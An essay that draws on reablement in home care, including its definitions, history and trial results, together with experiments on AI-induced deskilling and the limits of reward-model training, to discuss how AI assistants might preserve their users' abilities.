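# Reablement in home care as a guide for AI assistants that preserve their users' abilities

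## What reablement is and why it bears on AI assistants

Reablement is a form of home care, usually lasting weeks, in which staff help a person manage daily tasks again instead of doing the tasks for them. Most clients are older people who have lost strength or confidence, often after a fall or a hospital stay. Some countries call it restorative home care. Researchers compare it with usual home care, in which workers often do the tasks for the client. Designers of AI assistants face a similar choice between having the assistant do a task for users and having it help them do the task themselves.

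*Gianni's story*, a case on the Australian government's My Aged Care website, describes a man who could still do most things for himself after two falls at home but had lost the confidence to shower or use the toilet alone. Under usual home care, a worker would typically come at a set hour to wash and dry him and help him dress. This would keep him clean and safe, but he would need the same visit the next morning.

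A reablement visit to the same bathroom goes more slowly. The worker stays close while the client washes himself, and helps with the part he cannot manage. *Reablement* (2020), a guide for families from Britain's Social Care Institute for Excellence, says that support workers learn to stand back, observe, encourage and prompt. They may show the client another way to do a task, such as putting the weaker arm into a sleeve first. Because this takes longer than doing the task for the client, they tend to visit more often and stay longer than ordinary home carers. The guide warns relatives that they may wonder why the worker is not being more helpful. It says that stepping in to save time, or because the struggle is hard to watch, can set the person back. It also tells relatives not to leave someone floundering, and says that goals have to be achievable.

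Much of Gianni's programme happened outside the shower. An occupational therapist (a specialist in how people carry out everyday activities) prescribed grab rails, along with a shower chair and a toilet frame to use until the rails were installed. A physiotherapist came twice a week and set daily exercises for balance and strength. After eight weeks he was safe in the bathroom on his own. A government has every reason to choose a case that ended well for its website, so the story shows what the service involves, but not how often it succeeds.

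Care staff distinguish "doing for" a client, which means completing a task on the client's behalf, from "doing with", which means giving only the help the client needs to complete it. The Australian Department of Health's *A Practical Guide for Embedding Wellness and Reablement into Service Delivery* (2021) illustrates both styles with a training example about one client. Fay has hurt her wrist in a fall while cleaning the kitchen, and gets six weeks of support. In the doing-for version, the worker cleans while they chat. Fay is very appreciative but does none of the cleaning, and she ends the six weeks weaker and less sure of herself. In the doing-with version, the worker starts with the sweeping, the mopping and the wet areas while Fay dusts and wipes surfaces. Later Fay tries the mopping, and by the end she cleans the kitchen herself. The department wrote the story to persuade staff, so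 it isn't evidence that events go this way. But it matters for AI that Fay likes her worker and enjoys the visits even in the version that leaves her weaker.

### What counts as reablement

Researchers call the tasks that reablement addresses activities of daily living. *Effects on clients' daily functioning and common features of reablement interventions* (Buma, Vluggen and colleagues, 2022) divides them into basic self-care, such as eating, bathing and dressing; instrumental activities, such as doing laundry or managing medicines; and advanced activities, such as hobbies and religion, which are not strictly necessary for living independently.

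Agreement on what "reablement" means came late. Metzelthin, Rostgaard and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an internationally accepted definition of reablement*, tried to settle its meaning with a Delphi study, a structured poll in which experts answer several rounds of questions, each building on the last. They invited 112 people with experience of reablement, and 82 from 11 countries took part, about three quarters of them academics. The panel rated 30 candidate features for importance from 1 to 9. A feature was accepted outright if its median rating was 7 or more and the ratings were close together. Doubtful features went to a yes-or-no vote and needed two thirds in favor. The panel then ranked three draft definitions and voted on a refined version of the top-ranked one.

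Under the resulting definition, reablement aims to improve a person's physical or other functioning, to increase or maintain their independence in daily activities that are meaningful to them, and to reduce their need for long-term services. A trained team from several professions visits multiple times, assesses the client at the start and at regular intervals, and draws up a goal-oriented support plan. The team works through practice in daily activities, changes to the home, assistive devices and the involvement of family and friends. People are eligible whatever their age, capacity, diagnosis or setting. Unlike the other aims, reducing the need for services also saves money for whoever pays for them.

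Of the 79 experts who voted in the final round, 62 accepted the definition, exceeding the researchers' 70 percent threshold. Only 42 percent of the British experts accepted it, but the panel had just eight of them, so that figure reflects very few people. Most of the experts who rejected the definition thought it put too much emphasis on physical functioning. The researchers then broadened the wording on physical functioning, so the published definition differs slightly from the one the panel voted on. Nearly half the panel came from Denmark, Norway and Sweden.

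The definition sets no time limit because the panel could not agree on one, but in practice most programmes have one. Metzelthin and colleagues give 6 to 12 weeks as the usual length, and the Australian guide also puts most support within 12 weeks. *An investigation of Reablement or restorative homecare interventions and outcome effects* (Bennett, Allen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed eight trials, and the five that stated a length all fell in the 6 to 12 week range. Programmes in England are shorter. *The organisation and content of home care re-ablement services* (Rabiee and Glendinning, 2010) examined five English services in detail and found that the average was six weeks, though some people just out of hospital needed only a few days.

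The client chooses the goals, at least in principle. In a second briefing, for people who run or work in these services, SCIE (2020) suggests that staff ask, "What are the most important activities in your life right now?" Who does the work depends on the country. Occupational therapists have shaped the Norwegian service, where they work alongside nurses, physiotherapists and home helpers. New Zealand relies on support workers and registered nurses backed by a wider team, and some British services consist of reablement workers alone. All of these staff need training in holding back, and the training does not always work. On visits, Rabiee and Glendinning's team saw newly recruited workers involve clients more actively than retrained home helps did.

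Reablement is most similar to rehabilitation. Metzelthin and colleagues distinguish the two by noting that rehabilitation tends to follow an acute event, often under medical direction in a hospital or clinic, while reablement more often responds to a gradual decline and takes place where the person lives. The distinction is not firm, since English reablement services take many people straight from hospital, and some Norwegian researchers describe reablement as a type of rehabilitation. *Rehabilitation, reablement, and restorative care approaches in the aged care sector* (Gough, Damarell and colleagues, 2025) covers 41 systematic reviews of these approaches, only 14 of which defined the approach they covered. Results are therefore hard to compare across countries, because two programmes with the same name may have little in common.

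SCIE describes traditional home care as often long-term, means-tested and without goals, and reablement as short, free to those who qualify, and organised around goals that staff work out with the client. SCIE also offers training and consultancy in reablement, and its description of traditional home care is rather negative. Metzelthin and colleagues think reablement can also work within long-term care, as in the Netherlands or the United States, provided that staff keep doing tasks with clients rather than for them.

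*Reablement through time and space* (Clotworthy, Kusumastuti and Westendorp, 2021) traces the word to a 1940s editorial in the journal *Physiotherapy*, whose author wanted it to replace "rehabilitation" as the name for restoring disabled people to work. The modern programmes took shape around the turn of the century. In the United States, Tinetti and colleagues published an evaluation in 2002 of "restorative care", in which nurses, therapists and home health aides worked as one team towards goals agreed with the patient and family. In England, Leicestershire had a pilot under evaluation by 2000, according to a reference listed by Iriss, a Scottish social services institute. The five services that Rabiee and Glendinning studied grew out of council home help, after the councils passed long-term care to independent agencies and retrained their own staff. Australia and New Zealand built similar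 programmes, at first mostly under the restorative name. Sweden's first programme opened in Östersund in 1999, and Denmark followed in 2008 and Norway in 2012. Clotworthy and colleagues connect the rapid spread since the mid-2000s with governments' wish to spend less on long-term care. *Defining Reablement in the Dutch Context* reports that more than 15 countries have adopted reablement or are considering it.

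### How developers train assistants

An AI assistant starts out as a language model, a program that has become good at predicting the next word through training on a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to be useful. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads a request and two candidate answers and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a second program, the reward model, which takes a request x and an answer y and outputs a number r(x, y). They adjust it until the numbers predict the raters' choices, using the formula

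P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If the two answers score the same, the formula gives even odds. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that a rater will pick A about 73 percent of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88 percent. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

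Developers no longer get the score only from human ratings. They also use other AI models to rate answers against written principles, and they run automatic checks on code and mathematics, such as whether a program passes its tests. When an assistant works alone for hours, the score may apply to the whole finished job. In all of these cases, the score normally measures the quality of the work.

The helpfulness objective states what an assistant should achieve for its user. The reward is the number that training raises, and it stands in for that objective. Home care has the same gap between goal and measure. SCIE criticises services that measure progress by the number of tasks completed. An agency that counts showers given will record more per hour if its carers wash clients than if they help clients wash themselves, even if its stated mission is to promote independence.

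Counting satisfied clients would also fail to show whether they were keeping their abilities. If Fay had rated each visit in the doing-for version, she would probably have given her worker top marks during the weeks when she was losing strength. Ratings of single answers have the same weakness. The value of r depends only on a request and an answer, not on the user's ability next month, which the rater, who is often not the user, cannot observe. Suppose someone asks for help with a spreadsheet. One answer gives the working formula, and another gives half of it and explains the step this person keeps getting wrong. If raters prefer the first, training will keep making answers like it more common, even if the user can no longer write a formula by the summer.

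Ratings can still take ability into account. Raters may like a clear explanation, and developers can instruct them to favour teaching when a user asks to learn. But the score then depends on how the answer reads, and a fluent explanation may teach nothing. Automatic checks are even further from measuring what the user learned, since a program passes or fails its tests whether or not anyone understood it. It is also reasonable for a user to want the formula without a lesson.

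Finding out what happened to the spreadsheet user would require measuring both assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task with help available, and unassisted performance, which is how well the same person does it without help. In an invented example, the user scores 6 out of 10 alone and 9 with the assistant, and half a year later scores 5 alone and still 9 with the assistant. Anyone who looked only at the assisted scores would miss the decline. If lack of practice caused the drop from 6 to 5, it is deskilling, the loss of an ability a person already had. Deskilling is different from never acquiring an ability. Robert, an 89-year-old widower in the Australian guide, needed help with cooking because his wife had always done it, so he had no skill to lose. A student who has an assistant write every essay from the first term onwards is more like Robert than Fay.

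*If they're helping me then how can I be independent?* is the title of Wilde and Glendinning's interview study with 34 users of English reablement services and ten carers, and a user of an AI assistant could ask the same question. Reablement services have faced this problem for decades, so designers of AI assistants may be able to learn from them. Experiments show that excessive help can weaken people. However, trials have not consistently shown that reablement programmes beat usual home care, and Heaton (2025), in *Reablement of older people living with frailty*, points to two reviews from the same year that reached very different conclusions. Designers can take the risk of excessive help seriously without assuming that copying a reablement programme would solve it.

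## How help can weaken the person helped

In 1982 the physician Jerry Avorn and the psychologist Ellen Langer published a trial in which help with a simple task left nursing home residents worse at it. They assigned 72 residents to three groups. In the first group, someone actively helped each resident put together a jigsaw puzzle. In the second, residents did the puzzle themselves with only encouragement. The third group had no contact with the experimenters during this period. Afterwards, the residents who had received help did worse at the puzzle than either of the other groups.

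Lack of practice could explain why the helped residents fell behind the encouraged ones, who had placed the pieces themselves, but not why they fell behind the residents left alone, who had no practice sessions either. The help seems to have taken away some ability that people would have kept if nobody had come. Avorn and Langer called this "induced disability". With only 72 people in three groups, the size of the effect is uncertain, and a puzzle is very different from washing or dressing, which people have done for themselves all their lives. Still, most experiments with AI have no group like the one left alone, which makes it hard to tell whether the AI did harm or people just missed practice.

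### Experiments that take the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online. In each experiment, about half the participants worked through a first set of problems with a chatbot, GPT-5, in a sidebar. The researchers had given the chatbot every problem and its solution beforehand, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer at once. The sidebar then disappeared, and these participants tried three more problems on their own. The instructions had said that the chatbot would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. The control group did all the same problems without AI. Participants could skip problems and earned no more for correct answers, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

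While they had the chatbot, participants solved more fraction problems than the controls and skipped fewer. The table shows how both groups did on the three problems after the chatbot was removed.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: controls | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
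| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers wanted to analyse only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying the chatbot's answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with AI. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while the AI group kept its own. Liu and colleagues point out this problem and designed the second experiment to fix it.

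This time participants did three easy problems before any AI appeared, and the researchers kept those who got at least one right. The two groups then lost almost the same share of people, about 12 and 13 percent. The controls also had a sidebar, with worked solutions they had already seen, that disappeared when the chatbot did, so the AI group could not do worse merely because something had vanished from the screen. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but was still statistically significant. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would occur about 2 percent of the time. The difference in skipping was not significant and could easily have been due to chance.

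The third experiment replaced fractions with questions about short texts, and both gaps were significant again. So the evidence that AI makes people give up sooner comes from one experiment with a known flaw and a small one without it, while the largest of the three found no clear difference. The evidence for worse performance is stronger, since all three experiments found it. The two results overlap because a skipped problem counts as unsolved. In each experiment, the extra skipping was about half the gap in problems solved, so up to half of the lost performance may have come from people who didn't try.

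At the end of the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers, 27 percent had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12 percent had not used it. Those who asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped more than any other group. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, and those who did not use the chatbot solved 89 percent. The control group solved 77 percent.

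Liu and colleagues warn that the apparent harm from answers, but not from hints, is not necessarily causal, because participants chose how to use the chatbot. The non-users worked without AI throughout, as the controls did, yet beat the controls by 12 points. That lead is as large as the margin by which the answer-takers fell short, which shows how much the participants' choice might matter. There were only 37 non-users, so part of their lead may be luck. The rest presumably reflects the kind of person who ignores an available answer. The groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, but those were a poor test of patience or care.

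*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, puts several others in the same class, in which researchers randomly assigned access to AI but participants chose how to use it. To learn whether hints are safer, researchers have to randomly assign the kind of help, as some studies of hint-giving tutors do.

Other experiments have found no harm. In a 117-person experiment that the review describes, ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on what the writers learned. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) gave participants a follow-up exercise without AI and found no sign that earlier use had hurt anyone. Less-educated participants who had used AI did modestly better than those who had not. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI during a study session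 scored higher on a later test, and a smaller gain remained after a week. Students with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, so some of the immediate gain may not have come from learning.

These results show that people don't always get worse at what AI helps them with. The experiments differ too much to say exactly what separates the good outcomes from the bad ones. But Liu and colleagues made copying about as easy as it could be, and they paid people the same whether or not they learned anything. Someone doing fractions for $2.60 has a reason to finish, but less reason than a student with an upcoming test to ask for an explanation.

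### Losing a skill and failing to form one

It is also unclear whether anyone in these experiments lost an ability. Most adults learned fractions at school, and 15 minutes with a chatbot cannot have erased that. In the second experiment, people who took answers scored 11 percentage points lower on the final problems than on the easy ones at the start, while the controls stayed level. This drop may not reflect a lost ability, because two of the three final problems were longer and harder than any in the opening set. The controls may have improved enough through practice to keep up with the harder problems, while the people who took answers had practised less and did not.

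To detect deskilling, researchers need people who were already skilled before they had AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 of these examinations, and their average experience was 28 years. In late 2021, their four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The tool was on for some examinations and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients examined without AI (28.4 percent). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 such patients (22.4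 percent).

These doctors had already learned the skill, so if AI caused the drop, it is deskilling of a kind that matters a great deal to patients. But the study compared two periods without random assignment, and a lot changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. With so many more patients, the doctors may have looked more quickly. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, notes that the study has no data on how long they spent looking while they withdrew the camera.

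In the months after AI was introduced, examinations with the AI switched on found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before the doctors had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI had weakened the doctors' unaided work, and that trials comparing examinations with and without AI may therefore overstate what the tool adds. They could be right, but if detection was lower even with the AI on, something else about those months, such as the patients or the workload, may have reduced detection both with and without AI. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent is small enough to be chance, so we can't tell from these data which explanation is correct.

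A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent. Neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers could not show that any of the less experienced doctors' gain with AI lasted.

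Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Unaided performance might drop while people are used to having help nearby, then recover once the help is permanently gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on AI, since it gave them no measurable benefit even when it was on. The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

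*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which followed doctors at a single centre for three years. Their unaided detection did not decline, and the doctors who were good at the start improved. Some of the study's researchers had helped develop the AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI is changing clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one, which used three months of data from four clinics.

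The evidence that AI can stop people from forming a new skill is better, because it includes a randomised experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who used the programming language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a set of Python tools for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant, GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the average scores were 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the other group. The AI group was not significantly faster, though everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI did not.

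None of these developers lost an ability. Those who learned less were like Robert, the widower who had never learned to cook. The distinction matters to designers because a senior engineer who hands over routine code may keep the skill for years, as far as anyone knows, while a beginner who hands over the same code may never learn it. A test that measures only decline will miss this problem in a beginner, who never had the skill.

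How the developers used the assistant also seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six patterns of use. Four people had the assistant write everything, finished fastest and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Four others repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors; they were the slowest and averaged 24 percent. Seven people asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65 percent, about the same as the developers without AI. Two people had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86 percent, the highest of all. Because the groups were so small and people chose their own way of working, these figures are mainly leads for further experiments.

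In their pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people on the first recruitment platform who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after explicit warnings. The researchers moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues relied mainly on asking people not to cheat, and it is hard to know which way any cheating would have biased their results.

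### What happens over months

A 15-minute experiment cannot show whether an effect later grows or fades. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot, and say they do not know whether the harm lasts even for hours. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the coding tasks. Over months, people might lean on an assistant more and get steadily less practice. They might also notice that they are getting rusty, or work out which tasks are worth doing themselves. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply a 15-minute effect by the number of working days in a year, or to assume that an effect too small to notice in one session stays small.

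A longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), had people judge whether news was true over four weeks. They were about 21 percentage points more accurate with AI than they had been just before using it. When they then judged new items alone, their accuracy fell from one session to the next. This decline could reflect growing dependence, but *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the study had no comparison group that went without AI for the four weeks. People who never used AI might also have got worse, for instance because they were bored by the third session or because the later items were harder.

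The longest records come from schools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared students' work on mathematics problems before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, students spent less time on word problems that AI could easily solve, but only when unsupervised. Their unsupervised scores on those problems seemed to improve, while their scores on supervised tests fell. This is consistent with students letting AI do their practice and being less prepared for the tests as a result. However, the study infers AI use from timing and problem type, and much else has changed in schools since 2022.

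In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) combined 30 months of individual students' school records from a county in central China with a survey that asked 26,811 students, aged roughly 12 to 18, when they had started using AI. They compared the change in students' marks after starting with the change over the same months among students who never started. After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18 percent higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in monthly exams, which students took without AI, were 20 percent lower. Scores fell by 24 percent in high school entrance exams and 18 percent in university entrance exams, and the full loss took about two years to appear.

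If those figures are right, short experiments miss most of the damage. The figures are also very large. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes notes that monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely students' scores are spread), whereas an AI tutoring programme in Nigeria produced a gain of 0.31. Part of the difference arises because Strömberg and colleagues averaged marks over seven to nine subjects, which narrows the spread. They say the effect is about half as large by the more usual measure, which would still be more than double the Nigerian gain.

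The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have both led some of them to use it and lowered their marks. Demombynes gives the example of parents who leave to work in another part of China. The researchers reply that the marks of students without AI almost never fall by 20 percent, and Demombynes expects such events to explain only a small part of the result. Students also reported for themselves when they had started using AI, in some cases years later, although teachers had told them to check the dates they registered their accounts.

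About four in five AI users in the Chinese study finished their homework implausibly fast and got good marks for it, which suggests that the AI did it. The exam losses were concentrated among these students. Those who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well in exams, and they had not been better students beforehand. The loss seems to be shrinking, perhaps because students or teachers are adapting. Five months of AI use lowered students' exam scores by around 25 percent of the average score in early 2023 and by around 16 percent by June 2025.

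Most of this is a failure to learn new material. The monthly exams covered what students had recently been taught, and a teenager who lets AI do this month's geography has no earlier knowledge of it to lose. There is much less evidence about adults who already have a skill and use a general-purpose assistant every day. The closest evidence comes from the colonoscopy studies, where the AI only pointed things out on the screen while the doctor did the examination. But current assistants can carry out a whole software task on their own. Shen and Tamkin expected tools like that to harm learning more, because people would not have to think about what to ask, but their experiment did not test this.

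### Why help might have this effect

The simplest explanation, and the one with the most evidence, is lost practice. People get better at what they do, and someone who receives the answer hasn't done the work. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and they outscored the AI group by the most on quiz questions about finding errors. The Chinese students who kept putting in the time kept most of their marks. Liu and colleagues' study offers a small example, because one of its three final fraction problems exactly repeated an earlier one. The controls had either solved the earlier problem or seen the correct answer after getting it wrong, while someone copying from the chatbot could have got through it without doing any of the arithmetic.

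Lost practice cannot explain Avorn and Langer's result, though, because the residents whom they left alone did not practise either. Something about being helped must have made the others worse. Help may lower confidence. When a helper reaches over and places the pieces, the resident may reasonably take it as a sign that he can't manage. Home care workers know how much confidence can matter, as it did for Gianni in the shower. Liu and colleagues suggest, relatedly, that people learn what they are capable of by struggling with things, and that those who always have help never find out. This is plausible, but they did not test it. If they are right, praising a user for the finished work would not help much, because the user knows that the assistant did it.

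The other explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that people get used to quick answers. After a dozen fraction problems that each took a few seconds, one that takes two minutes feels like a lot of work, even though it is no harder than it was before. Each task a person hands over could then make the next one seem more tedious to do alone. The main evidence for this is the higher skip rates, which were not significant in the largest experiment. People may also skip a problem because they doubt themselves or have had too little practice to solve it, so skip rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. It would help to know how long people worked on a problem before giving up and how likely they thought they were to solve it.

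These three explanations concern what happens in the person being helped, while a fourth concerns how the people around them respond. Psychologists who observed older people with their carers found two patterns that tended to occur together. Carers responded at once when an older person acted dependently, for example by waiting for someone to do up a button, but mostly ignored the same person's independent actions. The researchers called these patterns the dependence-support script and the independence-ignore script. They found them in institutions and private homes, among staff and relatives, and whether the older person was in good or poor health. The patterns were strongest around personal care such as washing and dressing.

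If a lonely person gets company when they need help and is left alone when they manage, they have a good reason to need help. Carers can create this pattern without intending to, because a carer with six people to dress naturally goes to the one who is stuck. Chatbots have a similar pattern built in, because they reply to requests and can't respond to an email that a user wrote without them. The comparison is loose, and the experiments with AI have not tested it. A user probably misses a chatbot's attention less than a widow misses a visitor.

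Researchers have also trained carers to give older people attention when they did things independently, as well as when they depended on help. The older people became significantly more independent, so at least some of their dependence had come from how others treated them and could be undone.

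## What trials of reablement have found

People who receive reablement would otherwise get usual home care, so a reablement service has to do better than that. To find out whether it does, researchers have to give some people reablement and others usual care, then compare them months later. Experiments on excessive help cannot show this, because usual care may not involve excessive help, reablement staff may not hold back as much as they intend, and a reablement service involves much more than changing how carers respond to clients.

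Trials have compared reablement with usual care in Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Japan, among other places. People who got reablement have mostly gone on to need less home care. It is much less clear whether they can do more for themselves, or feel better, than people who got usual care, because both groups tend to improve.

### Care use

*A randomised controlled trial of the Home Independence Program* (Lewin, De San Miguel and colleagues, 2013) reports the largest randomised trial, of 750 older people in Australia who came to a home care service for help with personal care between 2005 and 2007. Half got usual care, and the other half got a programme of up to 12 weeks in which staff helped them find easier ways to do daily tasks, supplied equipment and taught exercises for strength and balance. The odds of still needing personal care were 82 percent lower in the programme group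 after three months (odds ratio 0.18) and 78 percent lower after a year (0.22).

Odds ratios tend to sound more dramatic than percentages. Bennett and colleagues, who reviewed this trial along with seven others, list the counts. At three months, 103 of the 375 people in the programme group still needed personal care, compared with 238 of the 375 in usual care; at 12 months, the numbers were 67 and 151. These counts give odds ratios of about 0.22 and 0.32. The published ratios differ, presumably because they adjust for differences between the groups or leave some people out, but both sets of figures show a large effect.

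Lewin and colleagues also measured daily functioning and quality of life in 150 people from each group. Both groups improved, and there was no significant difference between them in the intention-to-treat analysis, which compares people by the service they were randomly assigned, whether or not they received it. When the researchers instead compared people by the service they actually received, programme clients were better at instrumental tasks after a year, but the people who end up receiving a programme may differ from those who don't.

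Bathing may partly explain why so many more people in the programme group could manage without personal care, even though the groups' overall self-care scores were no different. Bathing was the most common reason for coming to the service, and fewer people in the programme group needed help with it at both 3 and 12 months. Someone who learns to shower safely on a chair no longer needs a morning visit, but this one change barely changes a score that covers many activities. Staff in an independence programme may also withdraw care sooner, since care use depends on what a service decides as well as on what the client can do.

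A New Zealand trial raises the same doubt. King, Parsons and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing the impact of a restorative home care service in New Zealand*, followed 186 clients of one agency for seven months. In this cluster randomised trial, the researchers assigned groups of clients, rather than individuals, to restorative or usual care, which makes it easier to keep the two services separate. The agency identified 29 percent of the restorative group for fewer hours or discharge, and nobody in the usual care group. Some of the 93 people receiving usual care could very likely have managed with less too, but probably nobody was checking. *Creating sustainable home care services for older people*, a thesis that appears to cover the same trial, describes a restorative service with an in-depth first assessment and a coordinator who also managed each client's care. The coordinator would have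 been well placed to notice when a client had improved.

In *Effects of Reablement on the Independence of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2019), Hattori, Yoshida and colleagues report a randomised trial of 375 people in Neyagawa, Osaka, Japan, who had mild disabilities and used long-term care services. Everyone could go on using standard care. The programme group was also offered 12 weekly sessions of two to three hours, in groups of up to 11, with individual goals and a 20-minute motivational interview each time. In the three months after the programme, 11.1 percent of this group used no long-term care services, compared with 3.8 percent of the control group, not counting people who had stopped because they had died or become more ill. About 14 people had to be offered the programme for one more person to stop using services. The trial ended early because recruitment was slow, and it fell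 short of the planned 600 people. The programme group also visited day services more often than the control group (26 visits on average, compared with 20), so some of the benefit may have come from extra contact.

Sweden is the exception. *Interprofessional homebased reablement intervention for older adults in Sweden* (Gustafsson, Söderman and colleagues, 2025) compared 120 people assigned up to three months of intensive reablement with 117 assigned ordinary home care. Three months after the programme ended, the reablement group averaged 30.7 hours of home care and the other group 33.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

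### Daily function

Several trials asked people to rate their own abilities with the Canadian Occupational Performance Measure (COPM). In this interview, people choose up to five activities that matter to them and they find hard. They rate from 1 to 10 how well they do each one and how satisfied they are with how they do it.

Tuntland, Aaslund and colleagues (2015), in *Reablement in community-dwelling older adults*, used it in a trial with 61 people in a rural Norwegian municipality. The reablement group's chosen activities became the goals of a programme that lasted ten weeks on average. Therapists drew up the plan, and home care staff encouraged people to practise every day. Most of the usual care group got the help they had applied for, such as personal care, meals on wheels or an alarm. After three months, the average performance rating had risen from 2.6 to 6.9 in the reablement group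 and from 2.8 to 5.5 in the usual care group. The groups did not differ significantly in grip strength or in how quickly people could get up from a chair, walk a short way and sit down again.

Langeland, Tuntland and colleagues (2019), in *A multicenter investigation of reablement in Norway*, repeated the comparison with a much larger sample: 707 people in reablement and 121 in standard care, across 47 municipalities. They did not randomise participants, and the comparison group came from places that had not yet introduced reablement. The table shows the reablement group's lead on the ten-point performance scale in each trial that used it.

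| Trial | Time after start | People | Lead of reablement group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuntland and colleagues | 3 months | 61 at start | 1.5 points | 0.3 to 2.8 |
| | 9 months | | 1.4 | 0.2 to 2.7 |
| Langeland and colleagues | 10 weeks | 695 | 1.6 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| | 6 months | 643 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
| | 12 months | 346 | 0.8 | 0.0 to 1.7 |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | 6 months | 237 at start | 0.6 (unadjusted) | not significant |

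A confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. In the second Norwegian study, the confidence interval for the difference at 12 months starts just below zero, so the difference is not quite statistically significant.

It is hard to say how much a lead of 1.5 points matters. The COPM manual treats 2 points as a meaningful change. Tuntland and colleagues reply that this threshold has little evidence behind it, and cite earlier research supporting 1.4. Langeland and colleagues cite a later estimate of about 3. But these thresholds are mostly meant for judging one person's change over time. An average lead of 1.5 points could mean that everyone gained a little more, or that a few people gained a lot.

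Participants also rated themselves, and they knew which service they were getting. Someone who has worked on climbing the stairs for ten weeks, with encouragement, may rate their climbing more generously than someone who has not. The reablement group had practised the activities they were rating, while the comparison group had only named theirs in an interview. Rating those activities is a reasonable way to judge a service meant to help people with them, but it does not show that people got better at anything else. Tuntland and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence or found easier ways of doing things, which would explain why their grip and walking did not improve more than the usual care group's.

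Physical tests give mixed results. Langeland and colleagues used the Short Physical Performance Battery, which tests balance, walking speed and rising from a chair and is scored from 0 to 12. The reablement group gained 1.3 points more than the comparison group by ten weeks, and its advantage was 1.0 point at a year. However, it had started lower (4.8 compared with 5.6), and its members were more motivated. The researchers adjusted for each starting score, but without randomisation the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways.

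A second New Zealand trial used the same test and did randomise participants. Morgan Parsons, Sheridan and colleagues (2013), in *A randomized, controlled trial to determine the effect of a model*, studied 205 people and found that physical performance improved significantly more in the restorative group. Bennett and colleagues thought this report had a high risk of bias, partly because the groups differed at the start. The trial's researchers also measured people's daily activities at the start but did not report how these changed.

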